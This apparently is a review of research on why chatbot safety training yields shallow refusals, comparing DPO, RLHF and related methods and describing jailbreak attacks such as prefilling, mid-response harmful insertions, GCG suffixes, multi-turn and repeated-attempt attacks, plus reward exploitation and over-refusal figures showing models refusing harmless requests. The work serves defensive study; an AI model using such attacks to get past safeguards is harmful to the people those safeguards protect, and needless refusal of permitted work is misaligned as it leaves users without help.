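Every answer in this example has the correct score, including the one that begins with "Sure" and then refuses, so a perfect reward can still produce shallow refusals. This is partly because training stops before it reaches the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which would multiply the odds of a safe ending by the same factor after "Sure" as at the start. But even the exact solution leaves the third token's probabilities as they were in the reference model, because all the remaining continuations have the same reward and the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ cancels out.

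How much this matters for real chatbots depends on the proof's assumptions. Young assumes that the measure of harm is fixed and known, and considers one answer to one prompt. The gradient is exactly zero only if nothing after the horizon could change the harm, which is rarely true of real answers. An answer that opens with "Sure, here is how" is harmless if it goes on to give only safety advice. For such cases Young proves a weaker result, that the gradient at a position shrinks as its token resolves less of the variance in harm. In the example, the first token resolves 82% of the variance.

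A language model uses the same parameters at every position, so learning to begin with "Sorry" might also make the chatbot more likely to start refusing partway through a response. Young shows that any such side effects beyond the horizon are uncorrelated with harm. But this follows directly from the assumption that nothing beyond the horizon can affect harm, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot would refuse more often after a harmful opening. Young predicts that it would not, and proposes measuring this at several positions.

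The proof also fits RLHF better than DPO, although Young applies it to both. RLHF trains on answers the policy generates, so it rarely trains on text that follows an opening the policy avoids. DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers, and its loss gives every token in them the same weight, including tokens far beyond the harm horizon. If DPO also produces shallow refusals, something else must weaken the signal from late tokens.

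### Tokens the model already predicts

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation that covers both DPO and supervised fine-tuning. Autoregressive consistency is a model's tendency to continue text the way it began. Under their definition, after some position in a refusal or a harmful answer, the pretrained model gives each next token of that response a probability above $1-\epsilon$, for a small $\epsilon$.

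Training has little to change at late positions, where the model already predicts the tokens well. When training raises the log probability of a token with probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit is $1-p$, which is 0.9 for a token at 10% but only 0.05 for one at 95%. Lyu and colleagues prove that, if the training steps are small enough, the late tokens stay predictable throughout and most of the update goes to the early ones. In Young's account, by contrast, late tokens get no signal because they don't affect the harm.

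The measurements support a milder version of this explanation. On 256 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned much higher probabilities to tokens after the first few in an answer, but the average levelled off at around 0.5. At that probability the gradient is still 0.5, and a long answer has many more late tokens than early ones, so predictability can explain why the opening changes most, but probably not why the rest would hardly change.

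How far into an answer DPO's effect reaches also depends on how developers run it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* trained three models on preference pairs in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of the rejected answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training, and the staged models also resisted prefilling better. So DPO can affect more than the first few tokens, although these figures come from answers to the same kind of prompts as in training.

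If a chatbot tends to continue whatever it has begun, harmful text in the middle of a refusal should also derail it. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a passage from a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and letting the model continue. Like prefilling, this requires the ability to write part of the chatbot's answer. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further supervised training and measured attack success rates with harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens:

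| Further training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | In the middle, 25 | In the middle, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after the most damaging insertion | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable to both harmful openings and harmful text inserted mid-response. Training it to recover from harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues had proposed, only partly protected it against insertions. Training on insertions protected it against both attacks. It also reduced the success rate of the GCG suffix attack on 200 HarmBench requests to 2.5%, from 34.5% for the original chatbot. That test didn't include the model trained on harmful openings, so it can't show whether training on insertions is needed to protect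 against ordinary jailbreaks.

Young proposes adding a penalty whenever the chatbot fails to turn back after a harmful opening. Beyond the harm horizon, this adds $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to the log-odds of turning back at position $t$, where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and a $\gamma$ below 1 weakens it at later positions. If the pretrained model turns back 0.1% of the time, $\mu = 10$ raises this to 96% with $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the probability of turning back at the twentieth token is only 0.4%. Stronger protection at later positions moves the chatbot further from the reference model, which could damage its other abilities.

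Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also blame weak gradients at late positions. They add a penalty on tokens to which the pretrained model still assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does, and report large drops in attack success on Llama and Qwen models. It is less clear that the penalty targets harm, because in an earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), the tokens whose frequency it changed included punctuation and formatting marks.

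### Separating refusal from unlearning

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO's loss is poorly suited to teaching refusals. The loss can fall because the harmful answer becomes less likely, even if the refusal becomes no more likely. As the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards grows, the gradient shrinks, so training may stall while refusals are still uncommon. In their experiments, DPO made the model less likely than the original to produce safe text after a harmful opening.

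Their alternative, DOOR, has one term for learning to refuse and another for unlearning the harmful answer. For a request $x$, a refusal $y_s$ and a harmful answer $y_h$, the loss is

$$-\log \pi\big(y_s \mid x,\, y_{h,<k}\big) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)$$

In the refusal term, $y_{h,<k}$ is the beginning of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point, so training teaches the chatbot to refuse even after it has started to comply. The gradient of this term stays strong until the refusal is likely, no matter how unlikely the harmful answer has become. The unlearning term lowers the harmful answer's probability below its value in the reference model, and its gradient shrinks as that probability falls.

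A refinement called W-DOOR gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. A token's weight is $(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is 5. Here $\pi^*$ is the token's probability in a model already trained on preferences, such as a DPO model, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its probability in the reference model. If "cannot" has a probability of 60% in the first model and 2% in the reference model, its weight is $30^{1/5}$, or about 2. A token with the same probability in both models has a weight of 1.

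Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. AutoDAN automatically searches for readable jailbreak prompts. Representation rerouting, a rival method, changes a model's internal representations of harmful content.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG suffixes | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
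| Supervised | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% |

DOOR did better than DPO on every attack, and W-DOOR did slightly better still. Neither helped much against multi-turn attacks, probably because the training data contained no long conversations. On Gemma, W-DOOR lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks more, from 55.4% to 34.7%. General ability hardly changed on Llama. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, was 57.7% before training and 57.3% after W-DOOR.

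Resistance to prefilling may not be a reliable guide to resistance in general, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is. In their own table, representation rerouting did much worse than DOOR against prefilling but much better against every other attack. Prefilling tests whether a chatbot can recover from a harmful opening, but a chatbot can also resist a suffix or a long conversation by never producing that opening.

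### Weighting the reasoning and the answer

Some developers have the model reason about a request before answering, so that safety depends less on the first words of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a chatbot to assess the request and then write a decision. The changes from training were spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision. But overwriting the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, so an attacker who controls the decision has some influence over the reply.

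In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) suspected that ordinary refusals involve little reasoning. They disabled the attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) that were most useful for telling true answers from false ones. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state could then tell true from false no better than chance, but it still separated safe from unsafe content almost perfectly. This suggests that the model doesn't need those heads to recognise obvious harm. The result is weaker evidence about disguised requests, which the model might well need those heads to recognise.

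The researchers therefore trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. In about 15% of the remaining failures, the reasoning and the answer disagreed, for example when sound reasoning was followed by a harmful answer. Standard DPO would reward or punish both parts together. Alignment-Weighted DPO computes a separate DPO loss for each part and weights it in proportion to how much the two responses in the pair differ in harm on that part. If the rejected response is 1 point more harmful in its reasoning and 4 points more harmful in its answer, the reasoning gets a weight of 0.2 and the answer 0.8.

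Hu and colleagues tested four models on 20 existing kinds of attack, including rewritten, encoded and translated requests. The table gives the average attack success rates and the accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Model | Attacks: DPO | Attacks: weighted DPO | MMLU: DPO | MMLU: weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.11% | 3.41% | 41.45% | 45.23% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04% | 0.58% | 50.64% | 48.52% |
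| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00% | 0.81% | 57.98% | 58.27% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.78% | 0.91% | 41.45% | 54.70% |

Standard DPO had already stopped nearly all the attacks on the two Llama 3 models. The weighted version brought larger gains on Llama 2 and Mistral, mainly on translated requests, where the attack success rate fell from 26.4% to 4.1% for Llama 2 and from 13.4% to 1.7% for Mistral. Standard DPO was slightly better on plain requests to Llama 2 and on attempts to persuade it.

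The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because the weighted version started from a model trained to reason and the standard DPO baseline apparently did not. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted loss still did better when both losses used the same data, but that model had little room for improvement. The apparent large drop in Mistral's MMLU score after DPO may be a copying error, since the published mean and spread are identical to those for Llama 2.

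### Preference tuning and supervised fine-tuning

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found preference-tuned chatbots much harder to jailbreak than chatbots with supervised fine-tuning alone. They attacked 13 open chatbots with GCG suffixes, which they call triggers. Six of the chatbots, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through RLHF or DPO for safety. Suffixes found on other models hardly ever worked on these six. Even suffixes optimized directly against Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points.

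The group also fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B to imitate answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The fine-tuned model copied the chat model's refusals, giving harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, but not its resistance to attack. Adversarial suffixes began to break it within the first few steps of the search.

Zhao and colleagues' DPO results seem to contradict this, since prefilling succeeded three times as often against DPO as against supervised training. The type of attack explains part of the difference. GCG suffixes, the attack that Reddy's group used, succeeded almost equally often against both methods, at 13.3% for DPO and 14.3% for supervised training on Llama, and 14.8% and 15.6% on Gemma. The supervised models had also been trained to refuse after harmful openings, which is what prefilling tests. Zhao and colleagues found that this training makes DPO more resistant to prefilling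 as well.

Reddy's group found a large advantage for preference tuning under suffix attacks, while Zhao and colleagues found almost none. Since the type of attack can't explain this difference, the models' training histories are a more likely reason. Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat on far more safety data than the small supervised models received, and had red-teamed it extensively. In a later talk, *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents* (Reddy, 2025), Reddy said it was unclear whether the preference training or the red-teaming made the difference. Zhao and colleagues probably began with chatbots that had already been through preference training, so their supervised versions may have inherited some of its benefits. Some of Meade and colleagues' searches also ended after 24 hours without finding a working suffix, which shows that suffixes were hard to find, not that none existed.

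Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained three pretrained models with supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning, or ORPO. ORPO is related to DPO but doesn't use a reference model. It trains on the chosen answer while raising that answer's odds relative to the rejected one. The table shows attack success rates on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT, which includes role play and encodings. It also shows refusals of harmless XSTest prompts.

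| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | With reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
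| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | With reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO roughly halved the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama and Qwen compared with supervised fine-tuning, and cut it much further on Gemma. It also refused fewer harmless prompts, so a general increase in refusals can't explain the gain. However, the supervised models were trained on 4,000 safety prompts mixed with 16,000 ordinary ones, whereas ORPO used 11,179 prompts with preference pairs from a safety dataset. Some of its advantage may therefore come from more safety training rather than from training against rejected answers.

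### Whether any method spreads refusal through the network

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for each model's refusal circuit, the internal components that cause it to refuse. A refusal that depends on very few components might be easier to defeat. They used activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal state on a harmful prompt with the corresponding part from a harmless one and measures how the tendency to refuse changes. An effect of 1 means the swap fully changes the behaviour, and 0 means it does nothing.

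In Llama with supervised fine-tuning, the strongest component was a single attention head that worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33. After training with reasoning, the strongest was one of the feed-forward blocks, the layers between the attention layers, with an effect of 0.90. ORPO spread smaller effects over several of these blocks. In Gemma, both supervised fine-tuning and ORPO spread refusal fairly evenly, with effects between 0.24 and 0.47, while training with reasoning made it uneven. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the largest effects under all three methods. ORPO therefore spread refusal more widely than supervised fine-tuning in Llama, but not in Gemma.

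Spreading refusal across more of the model didn't reliably make it safer either. In Gemma, the refusal circuit was evenly spread after both supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, yet WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time after one and 3.4% after the other. The analysis of individual components covered only the five most influential layers of each model, so it may have missed differences in other layers.

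The safer models also tended to score lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On 200 questions, Llama scored 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 31.5% after training with reasoning and 28.5% after ORPO. Gemma scored about 54%, 42% and 46%, in the same order. Guessing would give 25%. With so few questions, differences of under 10 points could be due to chance. Still, ORPO's results don't show that refusal can be both widespread and robust without reducing capability, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods has every property they wanted.

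How much strengthening refusal afterwards lowered MMLU scores depended heavily on the base model. When the researchers pushed Llama's internal state towards refusal, its score fell to between 0% and 4% under all three methods. Gemma's score stayed roughly constant, which suggests that refusal and knowledge are more separate in Gemma.

The wording of refusals may matter as much as the loss. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and linked repeated openings such as "I'm sorry" to refusals that depend on very few directions in the model's internal state. Fine-tuning on refusals with varied openings made refusals depend on more directions, and removing a single direction then suppressed fewer of them. In the released versions of OLMo 2, removing a direction suppressed more refusals after DPO than after supervised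 fine-tuning alone, though those versions also differ in their data. Removing a direction requires access to the model's internals, so the experiment doesn't show whether varied openings would also help against jailbreak prompts.

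## Whether a better reward signal makes a safer chatbot

Better labels, separate harm scores and written rules can correct how a reward model ranks responses. But a chatbot trained on the corrected ranking may still comply with harmful requests that the reference model was very unlikely to refuse.

### When refusal becomes likelier than compliance

In the exact solution to the penalised objective, a reward gap of $\Delta r$ in favour of refusing multiplies the reference model's odds of refusing by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. If the reference model refuses a prompt with probability $p$, refusal therefore becomes likelier than compliance when

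$$\Delta r > \beta \log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The right-hand side is $\beta$ times the reference model's log odds of complying. A correct ranking means only that $\Delta r$ is above zero, which is enough if the reference model already refuses at least half the time.

Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the reward for refusing a harmful request is 4 higher than the reward for complying. If the reference model refuses the request 10% of the time, this gap must be above 2.2 for the trained policy to refuse more than half the time. With a gap of 4, the policy refuses 86% of the time. Now suppose that an attacker rewrites the request so that the reference model refuses only 0.1% of the time. The gap would then need to be above 6.9, so the trained policy refuses just 5% of the time, even though the reward still favors refusal by 4. Forced openings can have this effect because of shallow alignment.

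The developer could restore the 86% refusal rate under attack by widening the gap to 8.7. Halving $\beta$ while keeping the gap at 4 would raise the rate to 75%. Reversing a wrong ranking, as risk-averse scoring did for some of the 187 pairs, may therefore not be enough alone to withstand the attack.

If training had no effect on disguised requests of this kind, the chatbot would refuse them about as often as the reference model does, which is 0.1% of the time in this example.

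### How a small reward error can produce a bad policy

A reward model can be right about nearly all its training data and still produce a harmful policy. Lukas (2025) calls this an error-regret mismatch in a summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which Lukas wrote with five co-authors for the machine learning conference ICML. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one under the true reward, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The paper calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret.

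A small enough average error in the learned reward provably guarantees a good policy if every combination of prompt and answer has some chance of appearing in the data. But the allowable error is proportional to the probability of the rarest combination. A prompt has so many possible answers that some must be extremely rare, so the required accuracy is unachievable in practice.

For any fixed error $\varepsilon$, the guarantee fails if some bad policy relies on answers that make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward model could greatly overrate those answers but be correct about everything else, so its average error would be tiny and the bad policy would still score highest. Lukas gives the example of harmful answers in many styles, such as different languages. With at least $1/\varepsilon$ styles that don't overlap (100 for an error of 1%), no dataset is safe, because at least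 one style must make up no more than $\varepsilon$ of it.

RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference model might seem to solve this, since rare answers start with a low probability. The researchers proved that it doesn't always do so. To see why, suppose that the reference model refuses 10% of the time, gives an ordinary harmful answer 89.9% of the time, and gives a harmful answer in a rare style 0.1% of the time. The refusal scores 4 and the ordinary harmful answer 0. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy's refusal rate depends on how the reward model scores the rare answer:

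| Score of the rare harmful answer | Policy's refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 86% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 8 | 58% |
| 12 | 3% |

The penalty protects against moderate errors but not large ones. By the same reasoning as in the refusal condition, the rare answer becomes more likely than the refusal once it scores more than $\log(0.1/0.001) = 4.6$ points higher. The error would also be hard to notice, because if the comparisons used pairs drawn from the reference model, only about 0.2% of them would include the rare answer. Even a score of 12 would hardly affect the reward model's measured accuracy.

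This worst-case analysis requires only that such a reward model could exist, regardless of how likely training is to produce it. Lukas describes the results as weak evidence and notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case. Reinforcement learning also can't reinforce an answer unless the model produces it during training. If the model gave one answer to each of 31,000 prompts, as many as InstructGPT used, an answer with a 0.1% probability would appear about 31 times, but one with a one-in-a-million probability would probably never appear.

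The theorem also explains failed training runs better than jailbreaks. A chatbot that learned to answer harmful requests in a strange style would fail ordinary safety tests, but jailbreaks work on chatbots that pass them. Still, similar reasoning applies to rare prompts, such as those containing Rando and Tramèr's planted triggers.

One remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, so that labellers see any answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can backfire. The policy's answers shape the next reward model, but standard training ignores that influence. The policy may then produce poor answers that score highly, and retraining on them can reinforce the reward model's errors. In small simulations, this was especially likely when the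 reward model was too simple to represent what people valued.

Gauthier and colleagues add a penalty that accounts for how an answer would change the next reward model. The penalty prevented the collapse in simulations and in training Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Their proof assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum, which is not generally true of large neural networks. Their experiments cover reward exploitation in general, so they don't show whether the penalty would reduce jailbreaks.

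### Attacks that adapt and repeat

A fair test needs attacks that target the chatbot being tested. Han and colleagues' adaptive attacker got past chatbots that had resisted almost every fixed attack. Fixed prompts can also make a new model look better than older ones. For one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that those models unsurprisingly did worse than the new one.

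A fair test also has to state how many attempts the attacker gets. If request $b$ has a probability $p_b$ of succeeding on each independent attempt, the attack success rate after $N$ attempts at each of $B$ requests is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big[1-(1-p_b)^N\Big]$$

The average success rate for a single attempt isn't enough to calculate the success rate after repeated attempts. Suppose two chatbots both comply on 2% of attempts. The first complies 2% of the time with every request, while the second complies 10% of the time with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest. After 50 attempts per request, attackers succeed on 64% of requests with the first chatbot and 20% with the second.

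In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) measured how jailbreak success grows with repeated attempts on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The attack made small random changes to harmful requests from AdvBench. On two of the models, it tried up to 10,000 variants of each of 400 requests. Most of the experiments required access to the model's internals, but a smaller test that changed only the request's text followed the same pattern.

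Training lowered the success rate of a single attempt at a typical request from about 49% on the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B to 1.2% on its chat version. The log odds fell by about 4.3, close to the reward gap of 4 in the example with $\beta = 1$, though supervised fine-tuning probably accounts for some of the drop. But at 1.2% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once.

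Extrapolating from a small number of attempts is risky. Earlier researchers had modeled the growth in success as a power law, a curve with a fixed exponent, but Biroli found that the exponent kept changing as attempts increased. Biroli's formula, fitted to at most 100 variants per request, predicted the share of requests that would withstand up to 10,000 variants with a typical error of about 23%. An earlier formula was off by a factor of 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for the other.

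A developer also needs a larger reward gap when attackers can try repeatedly. To keep the chance of any success in 10,000 independent attempts below 1%, the chatbot must comply in fewer than about one in a million attempts. If the reference model refuses 10% of the time, the refusal condition requires a gap of about $16\beta$.

With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 16 means labellers would prefer the harmful answer once in about 9 million comparisons, and no ordinary preference dataset is large enough to establish that. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1.6 is enough, which means labellers would choose the refusal 83% of the time. But a low $\beta$ also magnifies errors. At $\beta = 0.1$, scoring a harmful answer one point too high would multiply its odds relative to any correctly scored answer by about 22,000.

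### Who decides whether an attack worked

The attack success rate also depends on who judges the answers, and automated judges disagree a great deal. Biroli used two of them, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, to score the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. People then checked a sample of 500 without seeing the judges' verdicts. The table also includes results from a separate run with 10,000 attempts per request.

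| Judge | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that people found harmful | Requests never jailbroken in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 4.4% | 14% | 0 of 400 |
| HarmBench | 0.3% | 79% | 5 of 400 |
| Both agree | 0.12% | 88% | 39 of 400 |

By the first judge's count, the attack eventually overcame every refusal, but most of the answers that judge flagged were harmless. The stricter judge, however, may have missed many harmful answers. When people checked a sample of the answers that both judges had passed, they found about 3% harmful, with a margin of error from 1% to 9%. Both judges passed about 95% of all answers, so if the sample was representative, the harmful answers they missed would be nearly 3% of the total, far more than either judge caught. Even if the rate was only 1%, the judges would have missed more harmful answers than they caught.

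*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. Five of the judges used the same underlying language model and HarmBench used its own classifier, so most of the differences came from the judges' instructions and procedures. The most accurate judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer deals with each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of answers in the first set and 95.2% in the second. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%.

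High overall agreement can hide serious errors when successful attacks are uncommon. The second set contained 330 answers, 73 of them successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's judge gave the same label as people on 85.5% of the answers, but going by Mu's figures, it detected only 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly counted 30 failures as successes. Its labels would give an attack success rate of 26%, when the true rate was 22%. The two rates are fairly close because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, which may not happen with another chatbot.

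False alarms also matter more when attackers get many attempts. JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first set as successes. If a judge made these errors independently at that rate, a perfectly safe chatbot would appear to fail on 95% of requests after 50 attempts at each. Real judges should do better on plain refusals than on ambiguous answers, but small differences between training methods still mean little. For example, the 0.19-point difference between Hu and colleagues' two versions of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B is much smaller than the error rate of any judge in Mu's comparison.

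The ranking of judges is uncertain. The first dataset came from the same work as JADES, and the second from the work behind another of the six judges, so a judge and its dataset may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as success. Mu therefore gives more weight to results that hold on both datasets, such as JADES's lead. Both datasets are in English, and the human labellers sometimes disagreed.

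### The cost in refused harmless requests

A chatbot that refused everything would resist every jailbreak, so a fair test must also count refusals of harmless requests. The refusal condition shows how quickly these refusals can rise. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmless but alarming-looking request 5% of the time, and the reward for answering is 1 point higher than for refusing. With $\beta = 1$, the trained chatbot refuses 2% of the time. If the developer adds 4.7 points to the reward for every refusal, enough to restore the 86% refusal rate under attack in the earlier example, the refusal rate for the harmless request rises to 68%.

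In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off when they taught refusal to versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 that almost never refused. Their training data paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. The harmless requests came either from Alpaca, a general collection from which they used about 22,000 examples, or from a set of 248 that GPT-4o made by removing the harmful parts of the harmful requests.

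| Model | Harmless training data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes refused | Mathematics problems refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | No safety training | 85.7% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | Alpaca | 1.4% | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 | Matched requests | 8.0% | 59.2% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | No safety training | 90.7% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Alpaca | 0.5% | 99.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Matched requests | 4.9% | 51.6% | 0% |

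The Alpaca versions were the safest on harmful requests, but the Alpaca version of Llama 3 also refused nearly all mathematics problems. The matched requests restored most of its usefulness but led to a few more harmful answers. Both matched versions still refused over half of the harmless lookalikes from the hard subset of OR-Bench. These figures cover only plain requests, and the researchers detected refusals by looking for standard phrases, so they may have miscounted answers with unusual wording.

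Xue and colleagues' explanation is that a chatbot learns to associate refusal with every part of a harmful request, including innocent phrases such as "Can you help me". They had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with similar wording. Llama 3 refused 4% of the harmless versions before training and all of them after training only on the harmful requests. It still refused 71% when harmless Alpaca examples had 80% of the weight in training. It refused the harmless versions less often when their wording differed more from the originals.

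Other evidence suggests that developers can reduce over-refusal without giving up much safety. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless lookalikes. Their method, GOAL, adjusts the training updates from the lookalikes so they don't overlap with the main direction of the updates that teach refusal. It also trains the model to represent harmful requests and lookalikes differently.

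On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GOAL raised the share of hard OR-Bench requests that the chatbot answered from 26% to 77%. The chatbot's safety score stayed at 96% on JailbreakBench and fell from 99.8% to 98.6% on a second group of safety tests. Most of the gain came from training on harmless requests that look harmful, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning on similar data already raised the OR-Bench figure to 66%. Chen and colleagues measured safety on existing sets of requests, without an attacker who adapts to the new chatbot. An attacker might benefit from a chatbot that has learned to answer requests that only look harmful.

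### Commercial models and the filters around them

Commercial chatbots often have separate filters around the trained model. For example, Anthropic describes the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 as AI systems that accompany the model and detect and block dangerous uses. If a product refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter that preference labels did not influence.

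OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against jailbreaks without its production filters. One test used fixed prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of them from an attacker model that hadn't supplied any training data. Another used attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns, and counted the model as robust at a given number of attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that it refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

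These tests meet most of the conditions for a fair test. OpenAI also measured over-refusal and found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. But we can't tell from the results how much a better reward contributed. OpenAI credits the gain in robustness to new training against attacks, and it also changed other parts of training, from the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning.

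Testing a chatbot only with all its safeguards on can hide a failure in the model's training. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether a later OpenAI model would help people evade biological screening. With the separate classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused, while versions with all the production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. OpenAI's system card for this model also covers the two layers in separate sections, one on jailbreak robustness and one on real-time safeguards, as the contents of Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) show.

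The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes these two Anthropic products from 2026 as the same model, except that Fable has added classifiers. Running the same adaptive attacks on both would show how much the classifiers contribute. Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but because Fable includes the classifiers, this is weak evidence of how well the underlying model would resist attacks without them.

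Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* (2026) reports that Google has also added a real-time filter to Gemini 4 Argon. It also reports that Gemini's safety training stops most crude single-message attacks, so attackers now spread requests over several turns or hide instructions in material the model retrieves. Future AGI is a vendor writing about how to defend such models, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test with and without the filter.

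Filters can also block harmless requests. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers and accepts that they will block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. They also block some legitimate requests, which users can retry on a less capable model. A developer could therefore train a chatbot to refuse less and still sell a product whose filters block many harmless requests.

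A filter adds the most protection when it catches attacks the model fails to refuse. Suppose a model complies with 10% of attacks and a filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If these failures are independent, 1% of attacks get through, but if the same disguises defeat both, as many as 10% could. Shared failures are plausible, since Kim and colleagues' batch prompts worked against both the chatbots and Llama Guard 4.
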